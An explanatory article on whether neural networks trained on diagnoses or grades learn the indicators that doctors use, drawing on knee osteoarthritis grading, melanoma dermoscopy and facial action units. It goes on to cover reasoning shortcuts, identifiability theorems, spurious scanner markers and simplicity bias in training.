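# Do neural networks trained on diagnoses use the indicators that people use?

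## What does it mean for a network to use an indicator that people recognise?

A diagnostic neural network takes a medical image and returns a diagnosis or a severity grade. Doctors usually judge the same images by visible signs that a colleague can check, such as a bone spur in a knee or an uneven mesh of pigment in a mole. Each of these signs is an indicator, a property of the input that people can name and use as evidence. Research papers mostly call it a "concept". Many diagnostic networks learn only from the doctors' diagnoses or grades, without the indicators behind them. Such a network may learn to use the doctors' indicators, unfamiliar image features that give the same answers, or a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker that happens to correlate with the disease in the training images.

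### Networks, losses and labels

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. An x-ray enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The numbers that a layer computes for a given image are its activations. Networks for images often have convolutional layers, which consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say five by five, that slides across the image and gives a large activation wherever the patch beneath it matches the pattern of its weights. The last layer turns the final activations into a grade or a diagnosis.

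Training sets the weights. It requires a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct label. For a severity grade the loss is often the squared error, so that an output of 2.5 for a knee of grade 3 costs 0.25. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this over thousands of images. In end-to-end training it adjusts all the layers together to make one sum as small as possible:

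Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the network's output, yᵢ is the label and L is the loss. The label is high-level, meaning it is a summary judgement on the whole image. No term in the sum refers to an indicator such as a bone spur. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) contrasts this standard arrangement with networks that first predict named indicators and then compute the label from those predictions alone.

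### Knees and moles

Their main medical example is osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence proposed in 1957, and they look mainly for four signs. The gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone narrows as cartilage wears away. Bone spurs, or osteophytes, grow at the edges of the joint. The bone beneath the cartilage becomes denser, which doctors call sclerosis, and the ends of the bones eventually become deformed. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) reprints a version of the criteria in which grade 2 requires definite spurs and possible narrowing. Grade 3 requires moderate spurs, definite narrowing and some sclerosis, and grade 4 requires large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and definite deformity.

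Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study whose radiologists had scored 18 signs as well as the grade. They kept ten of the signs (narrowing, spurs and sclerosis at various places in the joint) and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. An ordinary end-to-end network is trained on only the x-rays and grades, and researchers can use the scored signs to check afterwards what it has picked up. However, except for narrowing, the radiologists scored the signs only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the agreement between signs and grades in these data therefore comes from those zeros.

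The other recurring example is melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists examine suspicious moles by dermoscopy, which shows structures just below the skin's surface. They can score what they find with the seven-point checklist, in which three major signs count two points each, four minor signs count one each, and a total of three or more means melanoma (summarised in *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*). The descriptions below follow *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021).

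| Sign | Appearance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | A mesh of lines, uneven in colour, thickness and spacing | 2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | An irregular blue blotch under a whitish, ground-glass haze | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Blood vessels of several different shapes, or milky-red areas | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Brown to black lines of varying length and thickness at the lesion's edge | 1 |
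| Irregular dots and globules | Round brown to black spots of various sizes, unevenly scattered | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | Dark areas without structure, either several or one off centre | 1 |
| Regression structures | White scar-like patches, blue pepper-like specks, or both | 1 |

None of these signs is conclusive. Massone, Hofman-Wellenhof and colleagues (2021) note in *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma* that an atypical network and irregular globules also appear in Spitz nevi, a kind of benign mole. Specialists also do not always agree on what a sign indicates. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, treat regular streaks as a sign of a benign lesion, whereas Massone and colleagues list melanoma among the lesions that show them.

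### Four claims about one bone spur

Lucieri and colleagues set out to verify that a skin-lesion network "learns and utilizes" concepts like those of dermatologists. Showing that a network learns a concept requires different evidence from showing that it uses one. The sentence "the network uses bone spurs" can mean any of four things, in increasing order of strength: the network's output correlates with spurs, its activations encode them, its output depends on them, or its output depends on them in the same direction and in the same cases as a radiologist's grade does.

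For example, an x-ray might show a knee with a moderate bone spur and a clearly narrowed joint space, and radiologists and the network might both give it grade 3. A copy of the image could be identical except that it lacks the spur.

A network's grades correlate with spurs if, over many knees, the grades tend to be higher where there is a spur. Testing for this requires only a set of x-rays with scored signs and the network's outputs. But spurs and narrowing tend to occur together, so a network that measured only the width of the gap would also give higher grades to knees with spurs. In such a network, the layers that carry the measurement would have the same activations for the original x-ray and the copy that differs only in the spur.

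If the network encodes the spur, the two images produce different activations, and a simple model trained for the purpose can tell from them whether a spur is present. But even in the network that measures only the gap, such a model would guess spurs better than chance, because a narrow gap makes a spur likely. A convincing test therefore has to include knees that have spurs without narrowing, or narrowing without spurs. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show how far such a correlation can mislead. They trained a skin-cancer network on images to which they had not added a certain artifact, the outline of a microscope lens, and then examined it on images to which they had. As they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the examination images from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a standard linear test gave to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the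 total, although the network had not changed. The result also depends on the kind of model used to read the activations, since a non-linear one can recover information that a linear one misses.

Encoded information may still go nowhere. Suppose an inner layer holds one number that tracks the spur and another that tracks the gap, and the later layers multiply the spur number by zero. Anyone can read the spur off that layer, yet the original and the copy both come out at grade 3. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves the general point with a classifier whose output depends only on a second quantity, and defines use by intervention. A classifier f with input O uses a property M if, for some pair of values m₁ and m₂,

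P( f(O) | do(M = m₁) ) ≠ P( f(O) | do(M = m₂) )

where "do" means that someone sets M to that value from outside, instead of merely finding images in which it has that value. Evidence of use must therefore come from changing the indicator, and nothing else, and watching the output. Koh and colleagues concede that this is hard in an ordinary network: even with a good reading of an indicator from the activations, it is unclear how to alter the activations so as to change that indicator alone. The gap between encoding and use is also more than a logical possibility. In the network that had never met the lens in training, Rane and colleagues found the lens in the early layers and almost no trace of it in the last two.

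A network may use an indicator even if a reading fails to find it, at least with the readings that researchers usually take. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, swapping the activations belonging to the objects for others flipped the answer, although a reading recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a reading of these activations recovered the count accurately, but the same swap no longer affected the answer.

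The difference matters to a hospital that needs to monitor a model or intervene. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that a finding is reliable for these purposes only if the model actively uses it.

A network may pass the test of use, with its grade dropping from 3 to 2 when the spur disappears, and still not treat spurs as a radiologist does. It might count them only where the gap is already narrow. It would then miss early disease, because under the criteria above a definite spur marks grade 2 even when narrowing is only possible. It might also respond to spurs only in images from one type of scanner, or lower the grade because of them in some knees. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role, because the same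 effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what a component does. They propose stating the supposed role in advance and deriving predictions from it, including predictions about what should stay the same. For the spur, that means comparing the network's changes in grade with those the experts' rule prescribes, across many paired images from early and late disease.

This assumes that experts all use the same rule. Kohn and colleagues cite a survey of cohort studies that found five different descriptions of the Kellgren-Lawrence grades in use. They also report the criticism that the scale has no grade for a knee with a narrowed joint and no spurs. A 2026 survey of knee-grading networks, *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*, ties the grade mainly to the width of the joint space, though it also lists criteria in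 which definite spurs mark grade 2. Anyone who claims that a network uses spurs "as radiologists do" therefore has to specify which radiologists, or at least which description of the grades, they mean.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a network's grade for a knee comes with the explanation "grade 3, because of a bone spur and a narrowed joint space". A radiologist will probably find this convincing, since a radiologist would give the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The knee explanation is faithful only if the grade depends on the spur and the narrowed space, but it can be plausible even if the network used neither. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from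 explanations written by people and so produces what people like to read, with no guarantee that the model worked that way. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

Doctors' approval of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people would not need the explanation if they could see how the model reached its output, so their approval measures plausibility. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is for particular models and cases. Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes a range of indirect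 tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### An early case: facial action units

The same problem arises outside medicine, in programs that name the emotion on a face. Psychologists have long recorded expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in the 1970s. It breaks an expression into action units, each the visible effect of a particular group of muscles. In unit 12 the corners of the lips rise, and in unit 9 the nose wrinkles. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, Khorrami, Le Paine and Huang (2015) asked whether a network trained only on emotion labels would learn these units.

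Researchers trained a small network with three convolutional layers on 1,308 images from the CK+ collection, labelled with seven emotions and "neutral". The network reached 95.1% accuracy. They then picked 10 of the 256 filters in the third layer. For each filter, they found the ten training images that activated it most strongly and reconstructed the part of the face responsible. The reconstructions looked like action units: mouth corners, wrinkled noses, and the round open mouth of surprise.

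To check this impression they turned to the action units that human coders had recorded for the same faces, which the network had never received. For each filter and each unit they drew up one histogram of the filter's strongest activations on faces with the unit, Q, and another on faces without it, R. They measured the distance between the two by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖R) = Σₐ Q(a) log( Q(a) / R(a) )

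which is zero when the histograms coincide and grows as they part. For most of the ten filters, the unit with the largest divergence matched the region in the pictures. Unit 12 came first for three of them. Khorrami and colleagues concluded that certain neurons "implicitly learn to detect" specific action units.

The histograms establish correlation, and they give some support to encoding, since activations that differ with and without a unit carry information about it. That support is weaker than it looks, because some unit has to come first for every filter and the images were the ones the network had trained on. The larger problem is that Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010), who describe the collection in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, assigned the emotion labels largely on the basis of the action units. A face could be labelled happy only if it showed unit 12, and disgusted only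 if it showed unit 9 or unit 10. Any filter that responds to happy faces, for whatever reason, will therefore correlate with unit 12. Khorrami and colleagues remark that people often show their teeth when they smile, so a filter for teeth would have produced much the same histogram.

A follow-up study has the same problem. In *A Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions*, Breuer and Kimmel (2017) took the few images that activated each filter most strongly and checked whether they all shared an action unit. The images did for 43 of 50 active filters, which they saw as a computational justification of Ekman's system. But a filter that responded to happiness, rather than to any particular facial movement, would also pass this test, because its images would share unit 12. Their better evidence for encoding is that the layers trained on emotions, once fitted with a new output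 layer, predicted whether units were present with 97.54% accuracy. However, by Lucey and colleagues' counts for 30 units, answering "absent" every time would be right about 88% of the time.

The pictures and correlations give no evidence about whether the network uses these indicators. Khorrami and colleagues did not switch off a filter to see whether the predicted emotion changed, or relax the corners of a smiling mouth while leaving the teeth and cheeks as they were. Without such tests, a network that predicts happiness from the lip corners can produce the same pictures and correlations as one that predicts it from the teeth.

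## Why does a diagnosis label leave the indicators undetermined?

Lip corners and teeth are interchangeable in training too, if every smiling face in the training set shows both. End-to-end training minimises a loss that depends only on the outputs f(xᵢ) and the labels yᵢ. Two networks that give the same output for every training image therefore have the same loss, even if one uses lip corners and the other uses teeth.

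Two networks with equal training loss can still disagree about new images. If bone spurs and a narrowed joint gap always occur together in the training knees, a network that measures only spurs and one that measures only the gap may both grade every training knee correctly. They give different grades to a new knee that has only one of the two signs. More varied training images can remove this disagreement.

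Two networks can also compute the answer differently even if they agree on every possible image. No labelled image can distinguish such networks. They depend on the same visible signs, because they respond identically to any change in the image, but their inner layers may encode different things.

### Re-mixed activations

The simplest example of such agreement needs only the last layer. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last activations, w·h, where h is the list of activations and w the list of weights. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the activations by Ah and the weights by (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and the output stays the same:

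((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h

For instance, suppose a network has one unit that scores bone spurs, h₁, and another that scores narrowing, h₂, and its output is 2h₁ + h₂. A knee with scores of 3 and 1 gets 7. A second network has units with activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, weighted by 1.5 and 0.5. For the same knee, the activations are 4 and 2, and the output is again 7. The two networks give the same output for every knee, because 1.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5(h₁ − h₂) equals 2h₁ + h₂. But both units in the second network respond to both spurs and narrowing, so a researcher who examined them one at a time, as Khorrami and colleagues did with their filters, would find no spur detector.

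If the preceding layers end in a purely linear step, multiplying that step's weights by A is enough to produce the mixed activations. A rule such as setting negative sums to zero rules out most such mixing, but the units can still be reordered or rescaled by positive factors without changing the output.

A probe, a simple model trained afterwards to predict an indicator from the activations, can still recover the spur score after this kind of mixing, because the score is half the sum of the two mixed activations. But the loss does not require the mixture to be reversible. A network could compute the single number 2h₁ + h₂ in its last inner layer and pass on only that. Its output would still fall if the spur disappeared, but a knee with scores of 3 and 1 and a knee with scores of 2 and 3 would both produce 7, so no probe could determine from that layer which knee had the larger spur.

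### Twenty-seven ways to be right

When signs are either present or absent, we can count the alternatives. Suppose a patient is sick if sign a or sign b is present. An inner layer has two units that take the value 0 or 1, one intended for each sign, and the rest of the network applies the correct rule, outputting "sick" if at least one unit is 1. The training images include all four combinations of signs. For each combination, the two units can take any pair of values that gives the right label.

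| True signs (a, b) | Label | Internal combinations that give this label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | healthy | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | sick | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | sick | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | sick | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

There is one choice for the healthy patients and three for each kind of sick patient, which makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. Only one is the intended assignment, in which every combination stands for itself. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula. If |S_y| is the number of sign combinations that share the label y, the number of assignments with perfect labels is

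∏_y |S_y|^|S_y|

which here is 1¹ × 3³.

Of the 26 unintended assignments, five keep the three kinds of sick patient distinct. One of these five swaps the two signs, so that the unit intended for a responds to b. Another 18 make two of the three kinds indistinguishable. The remaining three send all sick patients to the same internal combination, so the layer carries only the diagnosis.

All 27 networks nevertheless depend on both signs. A patient who has only sign a is sick and would be healthy without it, so a network that labels both cases correctly must change its output when a disappears. The same holds for b. The labels in this example do not determine the content of the inner layer.

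This changes when some combinations are missing from the training data. If every sick patient in the training set has both signs and every healthy patient has neither, the labels constrain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network can map each of the other two combinations to any of the four internal ones, which raises the count to 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Some of these networks respond to a alone and some to b alone. Doctors who want a network to use both signs therefore need training data that includes patients with only one of them.

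Recording the signs for some patients reduces the number of possible assignments. If experts record them for one of the three sick combinations, this fixes its internal combination, and 3 × 3 = 9 assignments remain. Marconato and colleagues also consider requiring another network to reconstruct the input from the internal combination. This excludes every assignment that maps two true combinations to the same internal one, but not those that only swap them.

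| Sick combinations with recorded signs | Assignments left by the labels | Assignments left with reconstruction as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 |
| One | 9 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Each additional sign doubles the number of possible combinations, and the number of combinations that need recorded signs grows with it. If melanoma labels followed the seven-point checklist exactly, 114 of the 128 combinations of its seven signs would reach three points and count as melanoma, and the other 14 would not. The formula then gives 14¹⁴ × 114¹¹⁴ assignments, a number with 251 digits. Training on the total score instead of the diagnosis would reduce the number of assignments, but the score would still not always identify the combination, because 16 different combinations add up to exactly three points.

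Restricting each unit's input can determine the indicators as fully as recording the signs does. Suppose one unit receives only the part of the image where a can appear, and the other only the part where b can appear. Each unit must then be 0 when its sign is absent, so that healthy patients are classified correctly, and 1 when its sign is present, so that patients with only that sign are too. Only the intended one of the 27 assignments meets both requirements. Cropping might separate spurs on opposite sides of a knee, but it is much harder to see how it would separate a mole's pigment network from the globules scattered over it.

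### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers use the term "reasoning shortcuts" for unintended assignments like these 26. The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. In the relevant systems, a network predicts indicators from the image, and a human-written rule computes the label from the indicators. The network is usually trained on labels alone. A reasoning shortcut can occur without a shortcut in the ordinary sense, such as reliance on a hospital's marker on an x-ray, because the labels may be right for every image even when the indicators are wrong.

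*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule has the same form as "sick if a or b". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should. The mistake shows only when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

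Most of the theory's assumptions make it easier to learn the correct indicators. The label depends on the image only through the indicators, each image shows unambiguously which indicators are present, and each combination of indicators has exactly one label. The system uses the true rule, and training data are unlimited and free of errors. The network that predicts the indicators can learn any function, so it can learn the correct assignment but also every wrong one.

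Write g for a true combination of indicators, α(g) for the internal combination that the network assigns to it, and β for the rule. The labels are perfect if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

and the number of reasoning shortcuts is the number of assignments α that satisfy this condition, minus one for the intended assignment. If two combinations share a label, α can put one in place of the other, and β gives the same answer. The number of shortcuts is then above zero. More images of the same combinations cannot reduce it, since the condition already holds for all of them. A correct rule cannot reduce it either, because the ambiguity comes from the rule itself: "a or b" is true in three different cases, and an answer of "true" does not reveal which of them holds. With the rule y = 2a + b, each of the four combinations has a label of its own, and no shortcut exists.

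Indicators are identifiable if the training data and the model's structure determine them uniquely. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the number of shortcuts is zero and the rule component satisfies a property called extremality, every network with perfect labels has also learned the right indicators. These conditions are sufficient for identifiability. Extremality roughly means that a network that splits its probability between two indicator combinations with different labels cannot give any label a higher probability than it would by putting all its probability on one combination. This property is needed because the count includes only shortcuts that put all their probability on one combination. When the count is zero, extremality also rules out shortcuts that split their probability.

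Four things determine how many readings of the indicators fit the labels: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the loss and the range of functions that the network can compute. Changing one of them is sometimes enough to leave only the correct reading. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads two handwritten digits separately and learns only from their sum. If the training set contains just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can get both sums right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct readings, so here the labels alone identify the indicators. The digit 5 has to count as 5 to make 10, and the values of 3, 4 and 2 follow from the other sums.

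An end-to-end diagnostic network has more freedom, because it also learns the rule that links indicators to diagnoses. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A network trained without indicator labels has no names for its internal variables, so they count a solution as correct even if it reorders the variables or reversibly renames their values, as long as the learned rule compensates. They call any other solution that predicts every diagnosis correctly a joint reasoning shortcut.

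One example is a network that reads two digits separately and learns only whether their sum is odd. With the digits 0 to 4, there are about 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the network learns it. But many of the 100,000 differ only in what the rule would do with internal values that the network never produces, and about 127 remain if such duplicates count as one. With the digits 0 to 8, even without duplicates, there are about 260,000 shortcuts with the fixed rule and about 4.2 million with the learned one.

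### What trained networks did

Counting the possible solutions doesn't show which one training reaches. In 2023, Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a network on three-bit inputs labelled only by whether the number of ones was odd, and they supplied the correct rule. The formula allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 assignments, or 4! × 4! = 576 with reconstruction. In the examples they show, training ended in a shortcut both with and without reconstruction.

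Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of model on three larger tasks. Two of the tasks use pairs of handwritten digits, and the label is either their sum or whether that sum is odd or even. The third uses computer-generated scenes of blocks, spheres and cylinders, which a logical formula sorts into three classes by the objects' shape, size, colour and material. The table shows two of the models. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, while a concept bottleneck model, trained here without indicator labels, had to learn its own. The table reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms and reach 1 when there are neither.

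| Task | Labels, rule given | Indicators, rule given | Labels, rule learned | Indicators, rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Class of a scene | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The sum task has no shortcuts if the network reads the digits separately, and both models learned the digits almost perfectly from sums alone. On the other two tasks, the labels were mostly right, but the indicators were poor even with the correct rule. An indicator score of 0.43 is still well above chance for ten digits, so the network kept some information about them. Some models with a learned rule lost nearly everything except the parity. They scored 0.80 on a measure of how far a model merges different indicators, which is the score that results from reducing ten digits to the two internal values that are enough to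 determine the label.

A variant of the parity task shows that a network can fit its training labels and still fail on new combinations. The training pairs included every kind except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit them by extracting each digit's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtracting the second from the first, which is simpler than learning ten digits. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. The concept bottleneck model reached a label score of 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had trained on and 0.01 on the missing kind.

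Bortolotti and colleagues then added remedies that require no indicator labels. Besides reconstruction, they used an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its predictions over all available indicator values, and contrastive learning, which rewards it for giving altered copies of one image the same indicators and different images different ones. Neither the indicators nor the learned rule improved on the parity task, even when all three were combined, although contrastive learning reduced the merging of digits. This fits the theory, because all three remedies discourage merging, but a network that reads every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3 merges no digits and still gets every parity label right.

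Even where the theory excludes shortcuts, how well the model learned the indicators depended on details of training. The concept bottleneck model in the table was trained with a small entropy term. Without it, the model's label score on the sum task stayed at 0.98, but its indicator score fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

Digits and simulated blocks are very different from x-rays, and the researchers chose two of the three tasks because they allow shortcuts. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a network that relies on shortcuts even though its labels are very accurate, but they don't estimate how often this happens in diagnostic networks.

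### When labels can identify indicators

Other theorems are more encouraging, though each needs its own assumptions. The one closest to an ordinary classifier appears in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The paper assumes that hidden variables generate the images and form clusters related to the classes. Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the hidden variables up to a linear transformation.

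That transformation is the re-mixing by the matrix A described above. Under these assumptions, a linear probe would find the indicators in the activations, but single units might not correspond to them. The result also requires enough classes. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by comparing them, so only the differences between scores affect the loss. Two classes give one independent difference, and five knee grades give four. Ten indicators that vary independently span ten directions in the activations, and a loss that depends on only four of those directions cannot determine the other six.

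Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, base their proof on differences between classes. Their condition, called structural diversity, is that for each concept there is a group of at least two classes in which only one class has the concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. If this condition and several further assumptions hold, the data determine every concept that depends on the class, apart from the order of the concepts and a reversible rescaling of each. The proof does not require the concepts to be of a particular kind or to combine in a particular way.

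A diagnosis with two classes, sick and healthy, fails the condition if the disease has two or more signs. The only possible group contains both classes, so the healthy class would have to lack the sign in question and have all the others. In "sick if a or b", the healthy class lacks both signs. With two classes, the condition can hold for at most two concepts, one found only in the sick and one found only in the healthy.

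More classes do not always help. In the knee grading criteria that Kohn and colleagues reprint, each higher grade keeps the signs of the lower ones and adds to them. If each sign counts only as definitely present or absent, bone deformity passes the test, because grade 3 has spurs, narrowing and sclerosis but lacks definite deformity. Spurs fail it, because the only grades without definite spurs also lack all the other signs. A set of different diseases with overlapping signs would be more promising than a scale of severity.

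Some partial guarantees remain when the full condition fails. Zheng and colleagues show that comparing two classes can separate the concepts found only in one class from those of the other. Comparing healthy and arthritic knees could therefore separate the signs of arthritis from everything that healthy knees show, but it would not separate spurs from narrowing.

The theorem's other assumptions raise further difficulties for a diagnosis. The concepts have to vary independently within each class, which they cannot do under the rule "sick if *a* or *b*", because a sick patient without *a* must have *b*. The smooth function that turns concepts into an image has to be reversible, and the estimated table of classes and concepts must have no more entries than the true one. Above all, the theorem concerns a model that reproduces the distribution of images within each class. That model has to account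 for everything that varies in the images, whereas a diagnostic network can discard whatever does not help with the label. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to end-to-end training on diagnoses, even if the diseases are diverse enough.

Marconato and colleagues also report a guarantee for networks that apply the same weights separately to each part of an input, as in the sum task. The guarantee requires that when all parts of an input show the same concept, the label is different for each concept. Sums meet this requirement, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 differ, but parity does not, because all three are even. If the requirement holds, the concept error shrinks with the label error, but for k parts the bound on it shrinks only as the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, a label error of 1% would limit the concept error to 10% times a constant factor. The guarantee does not apply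 to a diagnosis based on several different signs in one image, which lacks this repeated structure.

In real diagnoses, the indicators also do not always determine the label, though most work on reasoning shortcuts assumes they do. Some benign moles show signs of melanoma, and the ten knee signs that Koh and colleagues kept do not include deformity, which the criteria require for grade 4. Uncertain labels can, however, carry more information about the indicators than a strict rule would. Suppose that 5% of patients with neither sign a nor sign b are sick, 60% of those with only a, 70% of those with only b and 90% of those with both. A network that predicted these frequencies exactly would have to distinguish all four groups, so its output alone would reveal which signs a patient had. Distinguishing 60% from 70%, though, requires many patients and a well-calibrated network.

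The theorems about shortcuts show that some solutions give perfect labels with the wrong indicators, but not that training finds them. Marconato and colleagues state that a network can learn the intended indicators even when shortcuts are available. Training starts from particular weights, changes them in small steps and reaches some solutions much more readily than others, so the chance of learning the one intended assignment among 27 is not necessarily 1 in 27. A spur and a narrowed gap also look quite different, so a network that has to recognise both may well compute them separately before it combines them. A network trained only on grades may have learned to detect spurs, but its correct grades are not enough to establish that it has.

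## Which cue does a network learn when several predict the label?

If several cues predict the labels equally well, a network can fit the labels equally well with any of them. Often, though, one cue predicts the labels better than the rest, and networks that use it get a lower loss, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the disease.

Suppose half the patients in a training set are sick. A true sign of the disease appears in 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. One of the hospital's scanners stamps a small marker on its images. Staff use that scanner mostly for the wards with the sickest patients, so the marker appears on 95% of the sick patients' images and 5% of the healthy patients' images. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the marker occur independently.

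The weight of each cue as evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two groups:

sign: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

The absence of a cue is as strong evidence against the disease as its presence is for it, and because the cues are independent, their weights add. A patient with the marker but not the sign has log-odds of 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7, or a 68% chance of being sick, while a patient with the sign but not the marker has a 32% chance. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the marker whenever the two conflict.

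| Which cue gives the right diagnosis? | Patients out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both | 855 |
| Only the marker | 95 |
| Only the sign | 45 |
| Neither | 5 |

Following the marker gives 950 correct diagnoses, and following the sign gives 900. A classifier that follows the marker would also score 95% on new patients from the same hospital, so testing on them would not reveal the problem. At another hospital, where the marker appears on a random half of the images, that classifier would score 50%, while one that follows only the sign would still score 90%.

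The sign still affects the classifier's probabilities. When the marker is present, the chance of disease is 99% with the sign and 68% without it, so a network that outputs these probabilities uses the sign even though its final decisions never depend on it. Medical papers often evaluate such probabilities by the AUC, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC falls from 0.99 at the first hospital to 0.70 at the second, while the sign alone has an AUC of 0.90 at both.

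Koh and colleagues created this kind of mismatch deliberately, with photographs of birds whose backgrounds matched the species in training but not in testing.

### Easy cues and hard cues

When two cues predict the label equally well, which one a network learns depends on the network and the training procedure. In two studies from 2020, researchers examined this with artificial data, which let them control exactly how well each cue predicted the label.

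In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets they tied two of these features together, for example by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange, so that a network could learn the label from either. They trained two common convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and used linear probes to decode the features from the activations. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two were tied, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two were tied. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training. Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order of decodability in networks with random weights, so an untrained network gave a good indication of which feature would be easier to decode after training.

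The probes measured only what the networks encoded. Hermann and Lampinen tested use in a separate experiment with lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. To measure how much a network relied on one feature, they tested it on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, which made it the worse cue. By the log-odds above, its weight should have been 1.4, against 2.2 for the hard feature.

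*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) reports a more extreme version of this effect. In this paper, a feature is simpler if the boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces. A feature is simple if one threshold is enough, and more complex if the classes alternate in several bands. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find networks that rely on simple features.

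In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four types of network learned to classify these images perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four types reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

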